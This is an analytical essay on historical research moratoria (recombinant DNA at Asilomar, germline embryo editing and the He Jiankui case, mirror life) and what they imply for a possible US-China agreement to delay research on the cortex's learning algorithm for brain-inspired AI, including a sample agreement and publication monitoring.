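Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the hybrid into the bacterium, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later controversy.

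Splicing soon became much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that pieces from any two organisms will join. Boyer described experiments with it at a conference in June 1973. Alarmed participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or other cells. They asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to splice other animal DNA into bacteria. All 11 signatories worked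 in the United States, including Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the splicing technique together and could have done the deferred experiments sooner than almost anyone else.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the phrase presumably means that no violation came to light. The pause was fairly easy to keep, because it covered only some experiments and the signatories had proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he had already begun. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was less pleased, partly because the version of the letter in *Nature* omitted a word and so appeared to ban research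 he had done for years.

### From a pause to graded rules

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Around 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries, including five from the Soviet Union. None came from China, whose laboratories were not yet competing in the field.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without the strict categories that one working group had proposed. Sydney Brenner, of Cambridge in England, promoted the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that research could continue more safely. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the negligence suits and workplace regulators that scientists might face if someone got hurt. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The next morning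 they approved a statement that the organizers had drafted overnight. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen complained that he had not seen the final wording.

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, matches precautions to the estimated risk.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
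|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Small hazards that are easy to assess | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to cause more disease | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating a harmful organism | Safety cabinets, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Potentially severe harm | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

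Experiments with animal virus DNA, which the 1974 letter had stopped, could now go ahead at the moderate level in weakened bacteria. Berg and colleagues still wanted scientists to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with large cultures that could make harmful products.

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories the day after the meeting. In June 1976 the NIH issued its own guidelines, which were stricter, as the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* noted. Scientists who broke them could lose their NIH grants. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, other federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply, but Johnson (1982) wrote in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*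 that most companies complied voluntarily. Congress considered at least 12 bills on the subject and passed none.

Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines, and others applied modified versions, so a scientist who disliked the American rules would have found similar ones in many of the places with strong laboratories. Even so, in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that it had inadvertently broken the guidelines while cloning the rat insulin gene. The NIH could revise the guidelines quickly, and it eased the requirements for *E. coli* in January 1979 after no experiment had caused harm.

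The Asilomar solution would not transfer well to research on the cortex. Biologists feared that an organism would escape, so they could contain it and still publish their results. A learning algorithm is hazardous once published, and nobody can publish a weakened version that works only in the laboratory. Biologists also relaxed their rules after years of harmless experiments, but fully testing whether the cortical algorithm is dangerous would require building the kind of AI that worries Byrnes.

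### The embryo summits and He Jiankui

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that any resulting child passes the changes on. By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR, had made editing much more accurate. That December the American academies of science and medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) held a summit in Washington. More than 200 representatives from 22 countries attended, according to CAS (2015). David Baltimore, who had attended Asilomar, chaired the 12-member organizing committee, which included Berg and two CAS scientists.

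The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It called clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" for the proposed use. CAS described the outcome more positively, as an agreement to proceed with research and application in cautious steps.

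In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford, announced the birth of twins from embryos in which he had edited a gene, hoping to make the children immune to HIV. Xinhua's *Three sentenced in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that his team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two of the women became pregnant and had three babies between them.

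A second summit was about to begin in Hong Kong, and its organizers condemned the procedure as irresponsible and contrary to international norms. In the same statement, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they said it was time to define a responsible path toward clinical trials. They were therefore defending a temporary norm and were already discussing how it might end.

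China prohibited the birth of gene-edited babies but had almost no penalties for it. The Library of Congress (2018) found none in the 2003 ethics guidelines, and a clinic that broke separate rules on assisted reproduction faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,300. Criminal law did not specifically cover edited babies. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice, because none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. He was also banned from reproductive medicine for life, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies*.

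China then closed the gap with a criminal penalty. Since March 1, 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal could face up to seven years in prison, China Daily reported. A national ethics guideline of July 2024 says that clinical research on germline editing is "irresponsible and not permitted" (Wang, 2024, *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing*). Both summits had also used the word "irresponsible". Zhang (2024), in *China's ethics guidelines*, counts the guideline as at least the fourth national version of the ban in recent years.

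### Whether the embryo norm failed

The norm may have failed because a single scientist could break it. The *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) argued that the 2015 declaration was supposed to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves. He Jiankui ignored it within three years. A forged certificate got his project past ethical review, and the authorities started investigating only after he announced the result. The norm may even have made the experiment more attractive to him, since the first scientist to break it could expect to become famous. The court found that he had acted for "personal fame and gain".

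The other reading is that a norm holds if people treat breaking it as wrong. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, China's national biomedical institution, said in *Gene-edited babies* (2018) that they were deeply concerned by the claim. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist responsible, and Chinese legislators created a specific crime to cover such work. Beijing punished the people involved when it could have presented the births as a Chinese first in a field where Western scientists were holding back. This is the best evidence in the three cases against the idea that China will take up whatever the West declines to do.

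Embryo editing was also easy to give up, so the decision is weak evidence that China would give up a technology it considered strategic. The 2015 committee thought that editing embryos had a compelling medical benefit in only a few cases. A government that outlaws it loses little money and no military power, and China had a scandal to contain.

The norm failed to prevent the births, but it influenced what happened afterward. It is harder to tell whether the new law deters people, because a more discreet scientist than He Jiankui might never be caught. Zhang also notes that the national ethics committee lost its administrative function in 2023, which weakened one of the bodies overseeing the now stricter rules.

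For research on the cortex, prevention would matter much more than punishment. The Shenzhen experiment directly affected three children, and the court could stop the people responsible from repeating it. If a laboratory published the brain's learning algorithm, other people could still use it after the laboratory's director went to prison.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form to build its proteins and one to build its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and predators recognize ordinary microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror one. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a workshop, quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* that had already warned that mirror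 life would have a built-in immunity to attack from normal life.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that researchers have made mirror DNA, mirror proteins and mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and RNA. It gives an estimate that making a complete microbe would take 10 to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars.

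In December 2024 *Science* published a warning by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), *Confronting risks of mirror life*, alongside a 299-page technical report. The 38 authors worked in nine countries, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria*. About two-thirds were in the United States, and three were in China: Chenli Liu in Shenzhen, Weiwen Zhang in Tianjin and Xinguang Zhu in Shanghai. The others were in Britain, France, Germany, Brazil, India, Japan and Singapore.

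Some of the authors had spent years working toward mirror life, as two of them wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*. Like Boyer and Cohen in 1974, they were giving up their own work. The technical report calls on funders not to support mirror life and on scientists to pause research on it, according to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, and that the authors don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

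Funders have been slower to adopt formal policies. In late 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* noted that no major international non-governmental funder had adopted a specific policy on mirror biology. This is consistent with The Biologist, because a funder can announce what it won't support without writing a rule that binds its later directors.

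The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith represents, has organized meetings in several countries. It wants a global agreement not to proceed with the research, according to AMR.Solutions' *The threat of mirror bacteria* (2025). The American National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 and published its proceedings in 2026. By July 2026 the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the British government had commented on how to govern mirror life (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026, a newsletter on biological risks), though these comments fell far short of a binding ban.

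China's three signatories signed as scientists and can't commit Chinese funders or other laboratories, so their support doesn't settle China's position. Ting Zhu, whose group at Westlake University in Hangzhou is one of the leading groups in mirror-image enzymes, is not among the 38 authors. That doesn't mean he wants to build a mirror bacterium. Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly, which might make for longer-lasting drugs. But an agreement without groups like his would leave out some of the people best equipped to take the next steps.

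The effort to prevent mirror life has started before any company or ministry depends on the technology. That makes agreement easier, but it also means the norm hasn't faced a serious test. Mirror bacteria can't be made anytime soon, which is partly why nobody is trying to make them.

### Brain-inspired AI on the same five points

Byrnes would like research on the cortex's learning algorithm to come late, but this part of brain-inspired AI looks less suited to a moratorium than any of the three biological cases.

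| | Gene splicing, 1974 | Embryo editing, 2015 | Mirror life, 2024 | Cortical learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | Several, mostly American | Many laboratories and clinics | None yet | Few likely to find the algorithm, many able to use it |
| Forbidden act | Two types of experiment | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Building a mirror bacterium | No agreed definition |
| Value given up | Some months of research | Small | Small if mirror molecules stay legal | Potentially enormous, including military value |
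| Detection | Colleagues and papers, later also funders | A birth, if somebody reports it | A large project with visible steps | Papers, hiring and leaks |
| China's part | Absent | Co-host, then site of the breach, then a criminal ban | Three authors and a leading laboratory | A state program |

The number of groups is the most encouraging of the five points. The leading scientists with the skills to find the algorithm might be few enough for a meeting the size of Asilomar. Their number matters because a single breach can defeat an agreement. If, to use an invented figure, each of 10 groups has a 1 percent chance of breaking a norm in any year, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 40 percent. With 100 groups, it is over 99 percent. Any agreement would therefore probably have to come while the field is small and before the algorithm is known.

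The forbidden act would be much harder to define than in embryo editing. Doctors can tell whether a woman is pregnant, but experts could argue for years about whether a paper on how synapses change reveals part of the brain's learning algorithm. Even the researchers who wrote it might not know until somebody used it. Training a large AI system with a learning rule taken from the cortex would be a clearer act to ban, somewhat like implanting an embryo. But if Byrnes is right that a gaming card would be enough, nobody could enforce that ban.

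Brain-inspired AI differs from the biological cases most in how much value a pause would give up. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that gene splicing had no practical application yet. By contrast, investors have already put $500 million into Flourish, and China has promised a brain-inspired general intelligence system in its five-year plan. Scientists who observed the 1974 pause could also expect to resume their work within a year or so. Byrnes would like a very long delay, which would give people much more reason to break it.

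Violations would also be hard to notice. He Jiankui kept his project quiet even though it involved eight couples, two colleagues from medical institutes and two pregnancies. A theorist working with published data from other laboratories would need no patients and perhaps no collaborators. Mirror life, by contrast, would require a long and expensive series of steps, many of which other biologists would recognize.

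China would at least be easier to include than it was in 1975. Nearly all the Chinese researchers who answered the 2020 survey favored international safety agreements, though they may not have been typical. CAS helped host the 2015 summit and runs several of the main Chinese laboratories for brain-inspired AI, so it would be an obvious participant in talks about the cortex. But this time it would be discussing limits on research that it has promoted for more than a decade.

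## What an international agreement on NeuroAI research could contain

Governments have already agreed on some rules for neurotechnology, the devices and methods that read or change what the nervous system does. These rules are meant to protect patients, workers and consumers. An agreement on the cortex's learning algorithm could borrow from them but would also contradict them in places.

### Existing rules on neurotechnology

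The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology in December 2019. The *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* isn't legally binding. Its definition of neurotechnology covers tools and methods for observing or changing how human nervous systems are built and how they work, and also those that "emulate" them.

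The text seems not to cover brain-inspired AI, because its stated purpose is neurotechnology for health. It defines safety as an acceptable level of benefits and risks to health, which leaves out the danger of losing control of a machine. It also covers only the nervous systems of "natural persons", so on a strict reading it would exclude a learning rule discovered in mice or monkeys. The word "emulate" could still include brain-inspired AI, since a program that learned as the cortex does would copy one of the brain's functions, and the introduction mentions "brain-inspired sciences" as part of the field. But a more recent summary on the organization's website, the OECD's *Responsible innovation*, leaves "emulate" out of its description of neurotechnology.

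Two of the OECD recommendation's nine principles are relevant to withholding results. One is that governments and innovators should prevent harmful unintended uses before anyone deploys a neurotechnology. For a learning algorithm, acting just before deployment could be too late, because others could use the algorithm as soon as it was published. The other principle supports "open science", including shared archives of data "as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" allows exceptions, but an agreement to withhold findings about the brain would still conflict with the principle's main aim. China isn't an OECD member, but the recommendation is open to non-members.

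UNESCO's 194 member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a guide from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, it covers "devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system". A program running a cortical learning rule on an ordinary computer doesn't interact with anyone's nervous system. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) defined neurotechnology, neural data and a few other terms, but not learning algorithms or brain-inspired AI.

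Much of the recommendation concerns privacy and consent. For example, employers may use neurotechnology only on workers who have actively agreed to it. It also calls for government support for neuroscience, with grants, awards and tax incentives for medical neurotechnology. The recommendation isn't binding either, but UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. A voluntary text on brain algorithms could therefore lead to laws. But UNESCO would be an awkward place to write one, because the United States is due to leave it at the end of 2026.

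China issued ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research in February 2024. They deal mainly with the safety, consent and privacy of the people who use the devices. A Chinese laboratory that recorded from a volunteer's cortex would have to treat the volunteer properly, but guidelines of this kind don't cover what it does with a learning rule it finds in the recordings.

None of these texts restricts research on how the cortex learns. Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, finds a similar gap in Singapore's rules on brain-computer interfaces. One agency protects personal data, another checks that medical devices are safe and a third defends computer networks, but nobody is responsible for stopping an attacker from using an interface to influence someone's decisions. Existing rules miss the cortical algorithm in a similar way, because neurotechnology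 rules cover devices and brain data, and AI rules mostly cover finished models.

### Rules built on computing thresholds

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

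Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that such thresholds don't work for neuromorphic chips, which compute only when a pulse arrives. Their main example is IBM's brain-inspired NorthPole chip, which produced 42 tokens per second per watt when running a small language model, about 70 times the Nvidia H100's 0.58. The comparison favors NorthPole because 16 of its cards processed a batch of 28 requests, while a single H100 processed one request. The figures are also for running a trained model, whereas the legal thresholds are based on the computation used to train one.

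Byrnes's argument gives a stronger reason to doubt the thresholds, and it applies to ordinary chips too. A gaming card that does 100 trillion operations a second would need almost 3,200 years to reach the European threshold. If a human-level system could learn on that card in one year, its training would use about one three-thousandth of the threshold amount. Regulators could lower the threshold that far, but they would then have to deal with many harmless models, including small ones that universities train.

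Kashif and colleagues suggest two other measurements. One is the energy a chip uses to produce an answer on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 for graphics chips of similar accuracy. The other shows whether a system is still learning:

*weight-change ratio = connections that changed during a period / all connections*

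If 2,000 of a chip's million connections change, the ratio of changed connections to total connections is 0.2 percent. A sudden jump to 20 percent would mean that the system had started learning something new or that someone had tampered with it. Inspectors could check the ratio without seeing the connections.

These measurements would suit a neuromorphic chip in a car or a medical implant, where the maker has to satisfy a regulator, but they would be less useful for enforcing a pact on cortical research. A low energy reading shows that the hardware is efficient, and a high weight-change ratio shows that something is learning, but neither identifies the learning rule. A group that wanted to hide its work could also use a gaming card that reports nothing. Kashif and colleagues want developers to make their methods public so that outsiders can check them, whereas Byrnes keeps ideas about the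 cortex private.

### Where talks could take place

The International Brain Initiative, formed in 2017, links large national brain projects, including the American BRAIN Initiative and the China Brain Project. It would bring the right funders together, but it exists to help them share data and tools, so its members might not welcome a request to share less.

Foreign advisers to Chinese laboratories couldn't negotiate for their governments, but before anyone proposed the text of an agreement, they could find out privately whether their Chinese colleagues shared Byrnes's worry. Hannas and colleagues reported in 2020 that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' brain center in Shanghai had ten foreign advisers, from institutions such as Harvard, Stanford and University College London. The center for brain-inspired intelligence at the academy's Institute of Automation had 15.

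Scientists could also work through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Those limits apply to what AI systems do, so a pact on neuroscience would be new for the group.

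Zeng Yi would be useful at such a meeting. He leads the group that built BrainCog and sat on the United Nations advisory body on AI that reported in 2024. He could judge whether a proposed definition made scientific sense and explain it to officials. He would also be discussing limits on his own field, as Boyer and Cohen did in 1974.

Hannas and colleagues recommended looking for Chinese scientists who worry about safety and can reach political leaders. Nearly all the researchers in their survey favored international agreements, but they were less confident that politicians shared their concern, because leaders seldom give scientific arguments top priority. They were somewhat reassured that many Chinese leaders had technical training.

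China has proposed its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its planned design with 14 other bodies and documents on AI. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. As of June 2026 WAICO scored one out of five, and it was still unclear who would pay for it or make its decisions.

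Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University, also scored the priorities of each body:

*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. The formula treats safety as the opposite of development, so it can't show whether a body takes both seriously. China's action plan does list "safety and controllability" among its principles. WAICO's main purpose, giving poorer countries better access to AI, is a bigger obstacle to a pact on cortex research. A human-level system that ran on a gaming graphics card would be the AI those countries could most easily afford, so their governments would want a very good reason to help keep it secret.

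The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, by contrast, focuses on safety, but China wasn't among its founders. Guey and colleagues class it as an American-led group that admits countries by shared values.

The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has more suitable members, because a first agreement would need those two governments most. The dialogue is only a few weeks old, too early to judge by results. Its officials will also have more immediate dangers to discuss than a discovery nobody has made yet. Scientists would probably have to prepare a proposal elsewhere and persuade one of the governments to put it on the agenda.

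### A sample agreement

Proposals already exist for a mutual slowdown of AI in general. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. AI companies would be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their safety work. This openness would help with large language models, whose weights are very expensive to produce. It could be disastrous if a company had found the cortical algorithm, because the company would be revealing the dangerous part, the method, and others could reproduce the weights cheaply. An agreement on research into the cortical algorithm would therefore need a different design.

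The example below has six parts. Some adapt published ideas or historical practice, and the rest are invented for the example.

| Part | Main commitment | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Covered results | Hold back learning rules that need far less data than published ones | Invented |
| Medical exemption | Keep publishing clinical findings | Adapted from the OECD and UNESCO texts |
| Review before publication | Send papers that may be covered to a national panel | Adapted from Breit's committee of 1940 |
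| Notice between funders | Tell foreign counterparts about large new programs | Invented |
| Shared safety research | Study the brain's reward systems first and publish the results | Adapted from Byrnes and Grace |
| Matching | Keep each promise only while the other side keeps its own | Adapted from Joliot-Curie's condition and the proposed mutual slowdown |

**Covered results.** The agreement has to define the results it covers narrowly enough that most neuroscientists never need to think about it. The definition could include any written rule or working program, derived from research on brains, that matches the score of the best published method while using a tenth of the training data. Negotiators would choose the tests in advance. Researchers could still publish a study of which synapses change after a stroke, but not equations that let a computer learn in the same way.

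A laboratory could get around this definition by claiming that it found its rule through ordinary engineering. Removing the words "derived from research on brains" would close the loophole, but the pact would then cover every company trying to train AI on less data, and those companies would fight it. Partial results are also a problem, because a paper might supply one missing step without making any program learn faster, just as Fermi's carbon measurement didn't amount to a reactor.

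Another objection is that rivals could use a list of dangerous topics to decide where to look. How much the list would help them depends on how specific it is. Suppose there are 50 plausible theories of cortical learning, one of them correct, and a rival needs two months to test each. On average, the rival will find the correct theory after about 25 tests, or a little over four years. If the agreement names five of the 50, including the correct one, the search takes six months on average. If it mentions only learning in the cortex, the rival saves no time, because all 50 theories are about that.

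A definition based on performance avoids most of this problem because it names no theory. Governments may still infer from it that the subject is important, but Byrnes's published warnings and the money behind Flourish have already signaled that.

**Medical exemption.** Governments would insist on an exemption for medicine, but so much research on the cortex has medical uses that laboratories could abuse it. Exempting certain kinds of findings would be safer than exempting every project with a medical purpose. A team could publish that a drug helped stroke patients relearn movements, with the doses and results, but would have to submit for review a mathematical rule for how the patients' synapses changed. If a device maker needed the rule, a medical regulator could examine it in confidence, as regulators already do with trade secrets.

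UNESCO's distinction between therapy and enhancement wouldn't help here, because it separates two uses of a device, and the same learning rule could serve either. The exemption also wouldn't make cheating much easier to detect, because a hospital laboratory could run a forbidden program using only a computer it already had for permitted work.

**Review before publication.** Neuroscientists would send any paper the agreement might cover to a panel in their own country, which would have perhaps 30 days to clear it or ask for a delay. A joint panel would be easier to trust, but each country would see the other's best results.

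Scientists would need a way to claim credit for work they held back. Breit promised physicists that their withheld papers would keep their original dates. Today a laboratory could publish a cryptographic hash of its paper, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but once the paper appears, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the same text existed when the hash was published.

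The worst form of cheating would be for a government to withhold papers from foreigners and pass them to its own AI companies. The agreement could forbid this, but the other side would be unlikely to detect it. Each panel would also accumulate its country's most dangerous findings, so a spy could steal them from one set of files instead of dozens of laboratories. Reviewers could reduce that risk by reading papers at the laboratory and keeping no copies. Review would not cover results that scientists never submit or that they post online without asking.

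**Notice between funders.** A public funder would tell its foreign counterparts the general subject, the institution and the number of scientists before starting a program on cortical learning that costs more than, say, $1 million a year. The new BRAIN Initiative grants for teams studying brain circuits are about that size. The notice wouldn't describe any theory, so it would reveal little about which ideas to pursue.

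A funder could cheat by changing a program's title. Institutes that relabeled existing work to attract money for brain-inspired research could relabel it again to avoid attention. Companies such as Flourish would not have to report unless their governments required it. A theorist working alone would fall below the limit.

Notice would work better for experiments. Recording from thousands of neurons in a living animal takes surgeons, microscopes and an animal facility, and other neuroscientists tend to know who has them. This is the most promising way to verify an agreement without counting chips, because these people and equipment are much easier to see than the computer that analyzes the data. However, somebody might find the algorithm in existing data, such as the public MICrONS map of the mouse cortex, and notice of new experiments would not reveal that.

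An agreement could protect exchange visits by scientists, which would add to what funders report. Hannas and colleagues found in 2020 that the Institute of Automation hosted more than 700 foreign visitors a year and sent more than 320 of its staff abroad. A scientist who spends six months visiting a laboratory learns what people there are excited about, which no budget shows.

**Shared safety research.** Both sides would fund research on the hypothalamus and brainstem and publish the results. Cheating would be easy to detect, because each country would notice if the other's papers never appeared. A country might leave the safety work to its rival and spend its own money on the cortex. The research would still help, because in Grace's model that country's AI becomes safer by using the results. The list of topics would also reveal nothing about the cortex, because it would name the research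 that the two governments want done first.

This part of the agreement would be the easiest to start now. It requires no secrecy, fits the open science that OECD members have endorsed, and would be worth having even if the rest failed. Its main risk is that the recording tools would also work on the cortex.

An agreement could include **matching**, where each government limits its funding only while the other does the same. Past moratoria suggest that a single breach can defeat an agreement, so neither side would want to keep its limits after the other had dropped them. But matching can't undo a discovery once somebody has published it.

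Matching also means that a false alarm could end the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side cheats in 10 percent of years, that monitors notice 30 percent of real violations, and that they wrongly report a violation in 5 percent of honest years. Then 60 percent of their alarms are false. Even if both sides kept their promises for ten years, a given country would have a 40 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once.

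The governments could instead wait for two independent signs of cheating, such as a group of leading scientists who stop publishing and an unexplained order for recording equipment. If each sign is as reliable as the single alarm, 80 percent of double alarms would be real, and the chance of a false double alarm over ten years of compliance would fall to about 2.5 percent, but monitors would detect only 9 percent of real violations. Because the evidence will usually be weak, a first alarm should lead to questions and a visit, and only a confirmed violation should let the other side resume its research.

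### Monitoring what Chinese scientists publish

Hannas and colleagues recommended that the United States set up a permanent government body, possibly outside the intelligence agencies, whose specialists would read openly available Chinese sources and warn when research on AI or the brain was approaching a danger point. This would not need China's consent. They described existing American efforts as fragmentary and uncoordinated, and noted that China had run a system for following foreign science since the 1950s. They saw the monitoring as a complement to international agreements, under the slogan "trust, but verify", and were also open to mutual inspections.

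The search terms in their own study show how such monitoring works and what it can miss. They searched in Chinese and English for phrases such as 类脑智能 (brain-inspired AI), "brain-inspired learning" and "cortical model machine learning", and used fragments like "connectom" to find both "connectome" and "connectomics". A biology paper on what determines which synapses cortical cells strengthen might contain none of the phrases for brain-inspired AI, yet matter more to Byrnes than most papers that contain them.

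Tracking researchers works better than searching for keywords. Hannas and colleagues note that looking up the other work of authors already found typically doubles the size of a collection. If the scientists able to find the cortical algorithm would all fit in a meeting the size of Asilomar, a small staff could read nearly everything they write in English or Chinese, along with their job advertisements, grant announcements and conference talks.

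Chinese papers are becoming harder for foreign monitors to get. In 2023, CNKI, the database that Hannas and colleagues searched, cut foreign subscribers off from part of its collection. An agreement on withholding results would make this problem worse, since monitors depend on the papers that reviewers would hold back. If covered papers disappeared on both sides, an American analyst could no longer tell whether a Chinese group had stopped its research, was obeying the agreement or was hiding a breakthrough. Publishing the hashes would show that a laboratory had held something back but not what it was, so it would help only a little.

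Monitoring can give warning, but it doesn't slow anybody's research, so it can't provide the extra time that Byrnes wants. If the algorithm would run on a gaming card, a warning on the day of publication would be nearly useless, so analysts would have to recognize the partial results that lead up to the algorithm. That would require neuroscientists who could be doing the research themselves. The analysts would also have to agree on what a danger point looks like, which Hannas and colleagues didn't define.

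Still, it is the easiest of these measures to start, and it could reduce the pressure to race. When Hannas and colleagues looked closely at the Chinese program in 2020, they found nothing that called for an AI race. A body outside the intelligence agencies could publish a finding like that every year, and Chinese scientists could point out its mistakes.
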